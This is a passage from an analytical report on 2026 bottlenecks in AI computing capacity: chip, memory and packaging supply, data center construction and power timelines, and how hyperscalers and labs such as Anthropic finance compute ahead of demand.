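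Based on Chiam and colleagues' figures, a 10% fall in sales of phones, PCs and other consumer devices would free about 1.4 billion gigabytes of memory, which is just enough. But they believe memory makers had already planned for a fall of 10% to 15%, so sales would have to fall by more than that to free any extra memory.

Packaging capacity would be easier to find. If ten Rubins fit on a packaging wafer, 700,000 of them would need 70,000 wafers, or about 5% of the packaging wafer demand forecast for 2026.

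Chiam and colleagues expected phone sales to weaken as memory got more expensive, which would free wafers without anyone having to outbid phone makers. But TSMC's revenue from smartphone chips rose 10% between the second and third quarters of 2026. Some of that increase may be seasonal, because phone makers stock up before the holidays, and some may be due to the move to 2-nanometer chips, which cost more. Still, the increase suggests that phone makers were not giving up much capacity by the autumn.

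### Why suppliers built too little

The AI boom began in late 2022, but TSMC's yearly capital spending did not exceed its previous peak until 2025, according to Chiam and colleagues. TSMC had reason to be cautious. When it decides to build a fab, it has to guess what demand will be three to five years later and for many years after that. If demand turns out to be lower, TSMC is left with an expensive fab full of idle machines.

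Customers' forecasts don't solve this problem. Wei said in July that he believed each customer was telling him the truth, but that "all the truth together is not a truth." Each chip designer plans to win a large share of the market, so if TSMC built enough capacity for all their plans, it would make more chips than they could sell. TSMC therefore uses its own judgment to reduce the total. It also sends people to check on the construction and power supply of American data centers, so that its chips don't end up in storage.

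TSMC loses less by building too little capacity than most companies would. Its customers have few alternatives, so much of the demand it can't meet today will remain when its next fab opens. The delay mostly hurts those customers and their users.

Memory makers in particular fear overbuilding, because one company's chips are much like another's and prices collapse for everyone when the industry builds too much. In *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, Howell (2026) describes shortages across several industries but also notes the risk of future overcapacity.

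SK Hynix's accounts suggest that caution and construction time limit its expansion more than a lack of money does. Ganglani (2026) reports in *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* that the company made an operating profit of about $62 billion in the third quarter of 2026. It planned to spend at least $30 billion on capacity that year, just under half of that quarter's profit. It also planned to return $75 billion to shareholders, although much of that $75 billion came from a one-off gain on an investment.

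Long contracts reduce memory makers' risk of building too much, because customers promise to buy the memory before the factory exists. SK Hynix has agreements covering more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028, and Samsung is moving 60% to 70% of its capacity into binding multi-year contracts. These contracts should encourage the companies to build, but they make a sudden jump in demand harder to absorb, because most of the output already has a buyer and new customers have to compete for the rest.

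### Can Samsung, Intel or new machines help?

Samsung and Intel are the only other companies that make comparably advanced processors for outside customers. Both have room to grow. Samsung will make some of Tesla's AI chips and has started to supply Nvidia's data center business, and Intel has US government backing.

Moving a leading AI chip to Samsung or Intel would take years. Engineers design a chip for one company's manufacturing process, so a customer that switches has to adapt the design, make test chips, and then wait for the new supplier to prepare its production lines. Wei says this takes about five years. He has a reason to discourage customers from leaving, and a company that starts with a simpler chip could probably move faster. Still, anyone who wanted to use Samsung or Intel to meet a jump in demand in 2027 would have had to start well before the jump.

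Intel can help sooner with packaging, because it can package dies that TSMC has made. Wei welcomed this, since every chip Intel packages lets TSMC sell more processor wafers. TrendForce expects Intel to get some of the orders TSMC can't handle, but expects TSMC's process to remain the standard for AI chips until at least 2028.

Elon Musk's planned chip factory, Terafab, is unlikely to add much supply before the end of the decade, because it would still need cleanrooms and machines like any other fab. In October Wei said that TSMC was discussing whether it could use some of the factory's capacity, on the condition that TSMC run the plant.

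All of these companies depend on ASML for the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest circuits, since no other company sells them. In July TSMC said it saw no bottlenecks in its expansion plans. By October its chief financial officer was describing equipment supply as tight, but he said TSMC had arranged its orders well in advance.

In 2026, TSMC had no room for more chipmaking machines, so the supply of machines was not the main limit on processor production. It could become the main limit as the new cleanrooms open, because TSMC alone has nearly 20 fabs under construction and memory makers need EUV machines too. According to an analyst on TSMC's July call, ASML had announced the day before that it would expand its EUV capacity for 2028. Chipmakers that haven't ordered ahead may have to wait until then for extra machines. Any shortage would have little to do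 with the next generation of EUV machines, known as High-NA, because TSMC doesn't plan to use them until 2030.

### Will the shortages last until 2028 or longer?

The case for a long shortage depends mainly on construction times. Fabs that open in 2027 and 2028 will take another year or two to reach full output, and few others could still be started in time to open before 2029. Demand is also still rising. 郑 (2026) reports in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* that Wei said in October that the gap between supply and demand remained large. He said TSMC was expanding but its customers kept raising their orders, and he couldn't tell whether the gap would widen or narrow.

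The companies that predict a long shortage profit from the prediction, because customers who expect a shortage will sign long contracts at high prices. But those customers know the market well and have committed to buying much of the memory made in 2027 and 2028, so they must be worried about a shortage too.

The shortage could be shorter because high prices have already prompted a lot of construction. TSMC raised its 2026 capital budget from at least $52 billion to at least $60 billion during the year, and analysts expect between $75 billion and $90 billion in 2027. TSMC's packaging capacity and the memory makers' new factories are due over the same period. If demand slows as this capacity opens, the shortage could become a surplus. Investors were already reconsidering this risk in July, according to *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand* (Wang, 2026). By late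 October, SK Hynix's share price had fallen by more than half from its peak, partly because investors feared that delays in data center construction would slow AI spending.

The two cases differ more on demand than on supply. The factories that will determine output in 2027 and most of 2028 are already under construction, so chipmakers can't add much to them and have little reason to cancel them. Higher prices can still shift wafers from phones to AI, bring more packaging firms into the market, and lead chipmakers to equip their buildings sooner. I expect these changes to bring supply forward by months rather than years.

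Supply can grow quickly even during a shortage. The packaging figures allow a rough estimate of growth in 2027. If the industry met all the demand Morgan Stanley forecast for both years, it would package 1.9 times as many wafers in 2027 as in 2026. Suppose each wafer also carried 1.35 times as much computing power, the yearly improvement Dean assumed for a given area of chip. Output would then grow 2.6-fold, which matches the recent growth in the world's computing capacity. If TSMC had to do all the packaging in 2027, output would grow only 1.9- to 2.3-fold.

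At those lower rates, the world's chips would take 2.8 to 3.6 years, instead of 2.4, to meet a one-off tenfold jump in demand. This assumes there is enough memory for all the new chips and data centers with enough power to run them.

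## How quickly can data centers be built and powered?

If chip sales follow their recent trend, the world will buy about 30 million H100e during 2026. These chips need buildings and electricity before they can serve users. At the GB200's 1,200 H100e per megawatt, they would need about 25 gigawatts excluding cooling, more than all the AI chips running at the end of 2025 needed.

### From bare land to running racks

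A developer first has to secure land, a source of power and permits. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, who forecast data center construction for SemiAnalysis, treat a project as speculative until it has at least two of the three (*Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, 2026).

Builders then clear the land, put up the shell, and fit it with cooling units, transformers and switchgear (the equipment that controls and cuts off the current). The racks go in near the end, because they need both power and cooling. The process can take more than four years from land purchase to delivery.

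*How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (Lovely, 2026) gives typical American times for several of the steps. The table adds S&P Global's figure for permits and Epoch AI's figure for fitting out.

| Step | Typical time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Permits | 1 to 2 years | S&P Global |
| Grid connection | about 4 years | JLL, cited by Lovely |
| Delivery of a large transformer | 2 to 4 years | Lovely |
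| Shell | 18 to 24 months | Lovely |
| Finished roof to first operation | about 5 months | Epoch AI |

Most of these steps can overlap. A developer can apply for permits, request a grid connection and order transformers in the same month, and the utility can build its substation while the developer builds the shell. The largest companies now order transformers and switchgear while they are still planning the site.

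Fitting out is harder to overlap, and inexperienced developers underestimate it. In New Jersey, the developer DataOne planned to deliver 50 megawatts to the cloud company Nebius in four months, using prefabricated parts. The shell went up very quickly, but suppliers delivered late, and the cooling and electrical work took much longer. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that the job took 10 to 11 months, which is still very fast for the industry.

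Meta installed GPUs at one data center site before the permanent buildings were finished by housing them in climate-controlled tents. It cleared the site in late April 2025 and had the first structures up eight weeks later. According to SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026), this was the fastest project of the year, though Meta's 11 projects as a group took longer than the industry average.

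### Build times from satellite images

Epoch AI uses satellite images and permits to measure how long data centers take to build. It measures from when land clearing or building work first becomes visible. It counts a site as operating from the first sign that it is drawing power or, if there is no such sign, from 150 days after the roof is finished, if the cooling and power equipment is in place by then. A site reaches one gigawatt when the whole campus, including its cooling, can draw that much power.

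The largest American data centers take between 1 and 3.6 years to reach one gigawatt after construction starts, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). The shortest time is xAI's own projection for Colossus 2. These figures were largely forecasts. When Epoch AI published them in November 2025, it expected the first five sites to pass one gigawatt between January and July 2026.

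By November 2026, Epoch AI reported that the largest sites were going from empty land to first operation in under two years, though reaching a full gigawatt took longer. Since mid-2024, the record for power at a single site had doubled every 10 months (2.3-fold a year), and the record for computing capacity every 7 months (about 3.3-fold a year).

Data center construction has become faster as sites have grown, which is evidence against the rule of thumb that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the lead time. In mid-2024 the leading data centers had about 100,000 H100 equivalents, and Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to have 1.4 million in 2026. By the rule, a site 14 times as large should take about 14 months longer to build. SynMax tracked 138 American projects due in 2025, which accounted for about 82% of the capacity the country added that year. The median build was five months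 shorter than in SynMax's earlier data, and large sites took no longer than small ones.

Size slows construction less than one might expect because a large campus consists of similar buildings that open in stages. At Abilene, for example, each building draws roughly 147 megawatts. Builders can repeat one design, and the first building can serve users while crews work on the others.

The satellite record is approximate and incomplete, though. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, power estimates rely mostly on counting and measuring a site's cooling equipment, and they fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. As of 3 December 2026, the database covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. It includes only projects that have broken ground and have a good chance of being finished. The build times therefore leave out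 abandoned projects and any time developers spent securing permits and power before clearing the land.

### How xAI built Colossus in 122 days

The first phase of xAI's Colossus took 122 days, about a month less than the 150 days Epoch AI normally allows for fitting out a building that already has a roof. xAI put the chips in an existing warehouse and, according to Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, generated power on site instead of waiting for a full grid connection.

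xAI skipped the two slowest parts of a normal project and did the rest quickly. Other companies can do the same where they find a large empty building with gas and some power nearby, but the number of such buildings is limited. Colossus 2 is a better guide to what a very determined company can do at scale, and xAI projected that it would take 12 months.

### Why power takes longer than construction

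Time to power runs from the developer's first request to the day the utility can deliver the agreed electricity. In that time, the utility has to study whether the new load would overload its lines, plan any upgrades, order equipment, build lines and a substation, and get regulators' approval. Lovely reports that this took 12 to 18 months in 2022, so a data center that took 18 to 24 months to build had power by the time it was finished. With an average wait of about four years, the same building could sit finished but without power for two years or more.

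Waits for a grid connection vary widely by location. A 100-megawatt connection takes about seven years in Northern Virginia, the world's largest data center market, and Knuhtsen and colleagues report waits of seven to ten years in several metropolitan areas.

Speculative requests lengthen the wait for a grid connection. By April 2026, developers had asked the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, to connect more than 410 gigawatts of large loads, almost five times the state's record peak demand of about 85 gigawatts. Knuhtsen and colleagues judge that 311 gigawatts of this is for data centers that nobody will build. Texas now charges at least $100,000 for a grid study and requires developers to prove they control the site. Speculative requests have started to slow.

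Equipment shortages cause further delay. Some transformer parts take three to five years to arrive, and several major manufacturers have sold out their main product lines for three to four years. New factories don't help quickly. Hitachi Energy announced a transformer plant in Virginia in September 2025 and doesn't expect to open it until 2028. Meanwhile, American buyers imported more than 8,000 high-power transformers from China in the first ten months of 2025, up from fewer than 1,500 in all of 2022, according to Digital Watch's *Power hardware shortages are delaying AI data centre expansion, despite record investment*.

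The grid also needs more power plants, which have their own queue to connect. At the end of 2025, developers were seeking grid connections for more than 2,060 gigawatts of generation and storage, over twice the capacity installed in the United States.

The four-year average wait matters most for unplanned demand. Most sites that opened in 2026 joined the queue years earlier, when it was shorter. A developer who responded to a jump in demand by requesting a grid connection in late 2026 would, with an average wait, get it around the end of 2030.

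### Ways around the grid

Many developers therefore plan to generate their own power. Projects that use on-site generation, alone or combined with the grid, make up fewer than 10% of announced facilities but nearly half of announced capacity, according to the energy research firm Currence (cited in Patrizio, 2026, *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026*).

Gas is the usual choice, but large turbines are scarce too. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) cites waits of four to seven years. Smaller turbines, gas engines and fuel cells can arrive sooner.

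On-site gas also needs permits and a pipeline, as Oracle found at its campus in New Mexico. The campus was to run on two gas plants, each designed to emit just under 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, the level at which stricter rules apply. State officials calculated that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons. In April 2026 Oracle withdrew the turbines and applied to use fuel cells, which still needed gas from a new pipeline. The state refused to let the pipeline cross its land, and in May federal regulators opened a full review. In June Oracle still told investors it would deliver the campus in the first half of 2027, but Knuhtsen and colleagues expect first power in 2029.

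**Batteries** mainly smooth the power supply. Data Center Frontier's *The Trillion-Dollar AIDC Boom Gets Real* reports that the research firm Omdia expects suppliers to deliver 15 to 20 gigawatt-hours of batteries to data centers in 2026. That much storage would run all the AI chips in service at the end of 2025 for only about an hour, but an hour is often enough to cover a brief shortage or give a gas plant time to adjust its output.

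**Flexible demand** could free up the most capacity on the existing grid. Grids have to be big enough for the few hours a year when demand peaks. A Duke University study, cited by Dwarkesh Podcast, found that American grids could supply another 76 gigawatts if data centers cut their use for 0.25% of the year, or about 22 hours. That is two and a half to four times the 20 to 30 gigawatts Epoch AI expects American AI data centers to need by late 2027. Some of those hours are likely to fall when demand for inference is also high, so a provider would have to send requests to another region, run on batteries or make some users wait.

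**Existing buildings** can also handle some inference. Inference doesn't need one enormous site, so companies can spread it across places with 100 megawatts or less to spare. Many older data centers and telephone exchanges have space and power but can't cool the newest GPU racks. The chip company SambaNova sells air-cooled racks for such buildings. Anton McGonnell, a vice president at the company, said in an interview that new power and cooling equipment takes 18 to 24 months to arrive (Anthony, 2026, *AI data centers delays push inference chips into existing sites*). SambaNova has a financial interest in that claim, and nobody has published a good estimate of how much usable space these buildings have.

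### What speed is worth

Newkirk and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and the University of California, Berkeley tried to work out which source of power is cheapest when the cost of waiting for it is included. They modeled a data center with 100,000 H100s, which needs up to 131 megawatts, at 4,317 places across the continental United States. At each, they compared solar panels with batteries, a gas plant with diesel backup, and an ordinary grid connection. They designed the off-grid systems to meet the full load at least 99% of the time.

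They assumed that solar takes two years to build, gas takes four, and a grid connection takes between two and a half and five years depending on the region. They then valued every hour that a chip sits idle at $2.40, the market rent of an H100, and added that to the cost of power:

*adjusted cost* = (*cost of power* + *value of idle chip time*) / *electricity delivered*

The formula converts all three quantities to present values, so that later years count for less.

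Solar is expensive when it has to run a data center through cloudy weeks. In West Texas, the cheapest solar design delivered power at 27 cents per kilowatt-hour, while grid power in Houston cost 5.5 cents. For a site with 100,000 chips, the difference comes to about $190 million a year. But at $2.40 an hour each, those chips earn $2.1 billion a year, so each year of delay costs as much as about 11 years of the extra electricity spending.

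With the cost of waiting for power included, solar was the cheapest option at 85% of locations, the grid at the other 15%, and gas almost nowhere. When Newkirk and colleagues assumed that a gas plant takes three years instead of four, solar was cheapest at about 55% of locations, gas at 35% and the grid at 9%. The cheapest solar design sends direct current from the panels to the chips, which avoids converting it to alternating current and back. It cost 18% less on average than a conventional solar design.

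These results depend heavily on the value assigned to idle time, which is probably too high for many companies. A company that knows its power is four years away won't buy chips today, so the delay costs it only the profit it would have made, which is less than the full rent. At the median location, solar is cheaper than the grid only if a chip-hour is worth more than $1.61, so the grid is cheaper there if buying and running the chip takes more than 79 cents of the $2.40 hourly rent. However, H100 rents had risen to $3.28 by September 2026, which makes speed more valuable.

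Solar may also take longer than two years. The model assumes that developers can get land without delay and that direct-current equipment is readily available, although manufacturers don't yet sell some of the protective parts. Dwarkesh Podcast estimates that a one-gigawatt solar site could need 20,000 acres and 30,000 workers, or about 6,000 acres and a few thousand workers with simpler fixed panels. The study also leaves out gas engines, fuel cells and the common plan of starting on temporary generators, then moving to the grid. Its finding that speed matters more than the price of electricity is therefore better supported than its preference for solar.

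### Workers and neighbors

Building data centers takes many workers, especially electricians and pipe fitters. The 1.2-gigawatt site in Abilene employs more than 5,000 people. If the United States opened 20 gigawatts of data centers a year and each site took two years to build, about 40 gigawatts would be under construction at any time. At Abilene's rate, that would take about 170,000 workers, or 2% of the country's 8 million construction workers.

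Getting thousands of skilled workers to one small city is difficult, even though the national total looks manageable. Companies in Abilene have paid inflated wages and housed workers on site. Prefabrication helps because factory workers elsewhere can assemble whole cooling and power units, which reduces the skilled work needed on site.

Local opposition has grown quickly. By April 2026, legislators in at least 12 states had introduced bills to pause data center construction. On 3 November, Americans voted on 41 local measures to restrict data centers, by CNBC's count, and sided against data centers in nearly all of them.

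Local opposition seems to have had little effect on capacity so far. In June, Knuhtsen and colleagues found that local construction bans mostly covered places with no data centers and only early-stage plans. In Maine, where the governor vetoed a statewide ban passed by the legislature, developers had planned less than 5 megawatts. The November votes came after those findings and may matter more, but they are more likely to affect sites that would have opened in 2028 or later than buildings already under construction. Opposition can also delay a well-funded project without stopping it. In New Mexico, state officials ordered a public hearing after receiving about 7,155 comments on Oracle's plans.

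### How much planned capacity arrives late?

According to a widely repeated estimate, 30% to 50% of the data center capacity planned for 2026 will be late. Several reports credit the estimate to Omdia, but Omdia doesn't seem to have produced it. In April, Omdia analyst Bateman (2026) wrote in *The great data center delay* that 30% to 50% of the year's planned capacity would slip to 2028, and credited unnamed "industry analysis."

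The research firm Sightline Climate (2026) had published the same range two months earlier, but it said only that the capacity would not be ready by the end of 2026. Currence's July outlook uses the same numbers as Sightline, including the 777 data centers in the sample, so it isn't independent confirmation either.

Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports that Sightline counted at least 16 gigawatts of data center capacity due to open worldwide in 2026. Only 5 gigawatts were under construction, and the other 11 showed no sign of it. A typical build takes 12 to 18 months, so most of those 11 gigawatts could not open on time.

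Knuhtsen and colleagues at SemiAnalysis reply that Sightline's sample contains too many speculative projects and too few real ones. They counted more than 5 gigawatts under construction by just two hyperscalers in the United States alone. Their forecast for hyperscalers' North American data centers at the end of 2026 moved by only about 1% over six months of reported delays. SemiAnalysis sells a competing forecast, but other figures support its criticism. Latitude Media (2026) reports that the 16 gigawatts were nearly triple what companies built in 2025, which implies that Sightline counted about 6 gigawatts that year, while SynMax counted about 11 in the United States alone.

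Many announced projects are not built as planned. SynMax found that developers had initially announced nearly 600 American projects for 2026, totaling more than 30 gigawatts. By April it expected about 200 projects and 10 gigawatts, slightly less than the country added in 2025.

Real projects are also delayed, usually by months. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* cites a Financial Times analysis of SynMax data, which found that major projects for Microsoft, OpenAI and others would be more than three months late. The companies deny this. If 40% of capacity arrived exactly three months late, the average delay across all capacity would be only about five weeks. Some delays are much longer. MEED's *Big Tech struggles to deliver data centre promises* reports that in December 2025, Oracle delayed several of OpenAI's data centers from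 2027 to 2028.

Delays also matter less for growth if they happen every year, because a steady rate of delay postpones growth by a few months without slowing it. In 2025, 26% of the projects Sightline tracked were late, and many of those opened in 2026.

### Is power or the supply of chips the main limit?

The main limit on AI capacity has switched between chips and power several times since 2024, judging by whether powered buildings stood empty for lack of chips or chips piled up in warehouses for lack of power.

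Early in the boom, chips were the main limit because TSMC couldn't package enough of them. Power was less of a limit because many data centers that opened in 2024 had requested it when the wait was still short. By late 2025, the main limit was buildings. *What if the data centres are real* (Golding, 2025) points out that CoreWeave cut its revenue forecast because its data centers were late, although it had plenty of customers. In the spring of 2026, chips became scarce again, this time because TSMC had run out of capacity on its most advanced production lines.

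In November 2026, servers were going unsold and rents for chips already running were falling. Weaker demand explains both facts better than a shortage of powered data centers does. A shortage could also leave servers unsold, but it should have raised the rents.

A rough comparison suggests that buildings and power limited AI capacity at least as much as chips did during 2026. Arnold (2026), in *AI Data Center Build Advances at Full Speed*, reports that more than 23 gigawatts of data center capacity was under construction worldwide. If each site takes 12 to 18 months to build, between 15 and 23 gigawatts would open in a year, compared with the 25 that the year's new chips need. The gap may be smaller because some new chips replace old ones in existing buildings and because construction has been growing. But Arnold's total also includes non-AI data centers, which makes the gap for AI larger.

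People also disagree because power shortages are local, but chips are sold in a global market. A developer in Northern Virginia may wait seven years for electricity, but Nvidia can sell the same chips to someone in Texas who has power now. Power limits the world's total capacity only when too few sites worldwide have power for the available chips.

Companies can solve the power problem more easily with enough warning. Dwarkesh Podcast puts power generation at about 7% of a data center's cost, so a company could pay twice as much for it and raise the total by only 7%. The three largest turbine makers expect to sell about 100 gigawatts of gas turbines over five years for $100 billion. Doubling the price would bring in another $100 billion, enough to cover about 20 years of their capital spending at the current rate. They have been reluctant to expand since the early 2000s, when they built factories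 for a boom in electricity demand that then collapsed. Even with the money, new factories for power equipment take two to three years to start producing.

If demand jumped unexpectedly, new data centers with their own power could open in about two to four years, and those with an average grid connection in about four. A new chip factory takes three to five years to reach full output. Power is therefore more likely than chips to delay the first extra data centers, but chips are more likely to limit a very large expansion.

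## Will anyone pay to build capacity ahead of demand?

New capacity takes years to build, so someone has to order it before knowing whether customers will want it. Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, says a lab goes out of business if it buys too much computing power and can't serve its customers if it buys too little (Phillips, 2026, *Anthropic’s CFO Reveals the Compute Gamble That Could Sink Any AI Company*).

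Stockpiling chips is expensive because new ones keep getting better. Epoch AI estimates that computing power per dollar has grown by about 30% a year over the long run and 49% a year since 2023. At those rates, by the time a chip has sat unused for two years, the same money buys 1.7 to 2.2 times as much computing power.

### What an idle gigawatt costs

A typical AI data center costs $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, according to Epoch AI. IT hardware accounts for $30 billion of that, and the building, land, cooling and electrical equipment for the other $14 billion. Some published figures are closer to $30 billion per gigawatt because they divide the cost by the power of the whole site, including cooling.

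To turn a purchase price into a yearly cost, Epoch AI multiplies it by 0.24 for servers and 0.13 for buildings. These factors spread the price over the asset's life and add the return that investors require. If investors want 9% a year, the factors correspond to a life of about five and a half years for servers and 14 years for buildings. For one gigawatt:

*yearly cost* = 0.24 × $30 billion + 0.13 × $14 billion ≈ $9.0 billion

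If half the capacity stands idle, the owner loses about $4.5 billion a year. Switching off the idle half saves little, since the electricity for a full gigawatt costs only about $600 million a year. The loss rises to almost $7 billion a year if the chips stay useful for three years and falls to just under $4 billion if they stay useful for seven.

The higher the rent, the more capacity an owner can leave idle and still break even. Cape Fear Advisors compared rents on five-year contracts in October. At the lowest, equal to $9.7 billion a year per gigawatt, the owner has to rent out more than 90% of the site to cover the yearly cost of $9.0 billion per gigawatt. At the highest, $18.7 billion, renting out about half is enough. Contracts of a few months paid about $40 billion at a yearly rate, and a site could break even with less than a quarter of its chips in use for as long as such rents lasted.

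A cheaper way to prepare for a surge is to put up the building and its power supply early, since they take longest, and buy the chips later. An empty building with power costs about $1.8 billion a year per gigawatt, a fifth of the cost of one filled with chips. When demand arrived, the owner would need only about half a year to buy and install the chips. The plan fails if chipmakers have no chips to sell, as was often the case in 2026.

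### Spending has overtaken cash

So far, companies have been willing to risk building ahead of demand. Hyperscalers' capital spending rose from $241 billion in 2024 to $416 billion in 2025, and Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* puts it at $777 billion in 2026, an increase of 87%. Analysts initially underestimated this growth, raising their 2026 forecast from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion by July, according to The Next Web (2026).

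In June Epoch AI compared the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle with their operating cash flow, the cash a business generates before investment. Since early 2023, spending had grown about 70% a year and cash flow about 23%. If those trends continued, the five companies' total spending would exceed their total cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. The date shifts by a quarter or so depending on the starting point and how seasonal swings are treated.

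The autumn results fit this forecast fairly well. The table lists Epoch AI's date for each company alongside the results reported in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) and *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* (Herrera, 2026). Free cash flow is operating cash flow minus capital spending.

| Company | Spending passes cash flow, on trend | Latest results |
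|---|---|---|
| Oracle | before June 2026 | not given |
| Amazon | around June 2026 | free cash flow of −$42.4 billion over 12 months |
| Alphabet | first quarter of 2027 | used up cash in the third quarter of 2026 |
| Meta | third quarter of 2027 | quarterly free cash flow turned negative |
| Microsoft | third quarter of 2028 | expects positive free cash flow in the year to June 2027 |

Alphabet and Meta seem to be ahead of schedule, though a single quarter can mislead. Amazon's shortfall comes from its capital spending, not from a weak business. Its operating cash flow rose 29% to $168.3 billion over 12 months, according to Newsroom America's *Amazon Posts Record 13.9% Operating Margin as AWS Sales Jump 39%* (2026), but it expects to spend $220 billion on capital projects in 2026, up from $128 billion in 2025.

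All five companies remained profitable, and they can borrow or sell shares to keep building. Alphabet had raised $85 billion in equity by the time of Epoch AI's analysis, according to The Decoder. But a company that needs outside money can't ignore nervous investors the way it could if it paid for data centers out of its own cash. Amazon's shares fell 7% after its October results, even though its cloud business was growing faster than at any time in nearly five years.

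### Why Microsoft spent less than it planned

Microsoft's capital spending in the third quarter of 2026 was $45.2 billion, below its forecast of more than $50 billion (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B*). The company also lowered its spending forecast for the calendar year from $175 billion to $170 billion.

Microsoft lowered its 2026 capital spending forecast to $170 billion and blamed late deliveries. It had expected to rent GPUs from other cloud firms, but some of those contracts slipped into the first half of 2027, according to 金融界's *部分GPU算力合同延期，微软下调2026年资本开支预期至1700亿美元* (2026). Microsoft counts some long leases as capital spending, so delaying those leases lowers the 2026 total. Its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said demand still exceeded supply.

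Other evidence supports Hood, though a company that had begun to doubt demand might say the same. Revenue from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, grew 48%. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Reports $45.2 Billion in Capital Spending and Delayed Capacity Deliveries* (2026), IREN, a specialist AI cloud firm, moved a revenue target of more than $4 billion a year into 2027, and Microsoft was reportedly reviewing its relationships with such suppliers. The cut for the year is only 3%, and Microsoft expected to spend more than $50 billion in the following quarter. The shortfall therefore suggests slow construction more than unwillingness to pay.

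### How Anthropic borrowed $50 billion

Anthropic announced in November 2025 that it would invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Its revenue was less than $9 billion a year, too little to cover this, but investors lent nearly the whole amount, much of it before Anthropic's revenue grew sharply in 2026. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces these loans and concludes that money is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier labs.

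The larger part, $34.5 billion, pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPUs. A company created for the deal borrows the money, buys the TPU racks and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's rent repays the lenders. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as racks arrive, which keeps the debt roughly in line with the hardware they could sell if Anthropic stopped paying. If the sale didn't raise enough, Broadcom, which supplies the TPUs, would cover losses on $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported maximum of $29 billion.

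Another $15.2 billion in loans pays for five data centers with room for 1.43 gigawatts of servers. The cloud company Fluidstack will rent them and supply the capacity to Anthropic, and Google has promised to cover part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying. The two sets of loans come to about $45 billion per gigawatt, enough to cover the whole cost of a typical site.

Most of the lenders who rely on Broadcom's guarantee get 5.75% interest. Those who lent the remaining $4.5 billion without it get 8.5%, partly because they are also last in line for repayment. If Anthropic had to pay 8.5% on the $24 billion that now costs 5.75%, it would owe another $660 million a year, about 7% of the yearly cost of a gigawatt. It could probably afford that, but it is less clear whether anyone would have lent so much without a guarantee.

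The case is therefore good evidence that lenders trust Broadcom and Google, but much weaker evidence that they trust AI labs. Broadcom and its partners want to finance more than 20 gigawatts this way by the end of 2028. If Broadcom backed all of it on the same terms, its maximum exposure would be $580 billion, less whatever the labs had already repaid. Other companies could guarantee some of the debt, but they would probably also depend on AI spending, so a slump would weaken the borrowers and their guarantors together.

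Smaller companies find money harder to get. The Information described capital as the main bottleneck in AI construction when introducing a panel of executives from the cloud firms Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda. This is compatible with Epoch AI's conclusion, since two of the world's richest technology companies backed Anthropic's leases.

### Are the orders real?

Sceptics think investors are paying for demand that won't last. In *The AI infrastructure paradox*, Forss (2026) regards announced demand as a poor guide to lasting investment. On this view, orders are inflated and come mostly from a few customers that lose money.

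The orders are concentrated. Anthropic alone has committed to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing, more than all the hyperscalers' combined capital spending in 2026. It has to pay $70 billion of that within 12 months, according to ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026).

The total overstates firm demand. It appears to include up to $120.5 billion for chips from SpaceXAI, but either side can cancel those agreements on 90 days' notice from early 2027 (Zinner, 2026, *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*). Some of the money also comes from Anthropic's own suppliers. Google and Amazon bought about $15 billion of Anthropic's shares in the spring of 2026 and offered up to $35 billion more on certain conditions. Together, those sums equal about a fifth of the $231 billion that Anthropic must spend with the two companies,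 so most of the money has to come from elsewhere.

Calling Anthropic unprofitable is only partly fair. After an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, it made an operating loss of $567 million in the third on revenue of $17 billion. But that quarter's costs included a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic's cash flow was positive in the first half of the year, and that its huge reported net loss came mainly from an accounting adjustment.

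Anthropic can pay its bills for the next year or two. The $70 billion due within 12 months is about what it would earn in a year at its third-quarter pace, and it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Its ability to pay the remaining $825 billion depends on growth, because even spread evenly over ten years, the payments would be more each year than it now earns. Revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, but growing 47% every quarter would still more than quadruple revenue in a year.

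OpenAI matters as much, and less is known about its finances. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that the two labs' combined annualized revenue rose from $30 billion to $105 billion between the start of the year and August. That demand is real, but it could still fall short of the capacity the labs have ordered.

### Who carries the risk

Long contracts move the risk of idle capacity from the supplier to the customer. Anthropic's agreements with Microsoft, Google and Amazon require minimum payments "regardless of actual usage". The supplier can borrow against those payments and start building years before the users arrive.

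Anthropic can't pass the risk on to its customers. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many can leave with little or no notice (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). In June it had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, roughly 1% of what it has since promised to pay its suppliers. It has started offering customers cheaper tokens in return for multi-year minimum payments.

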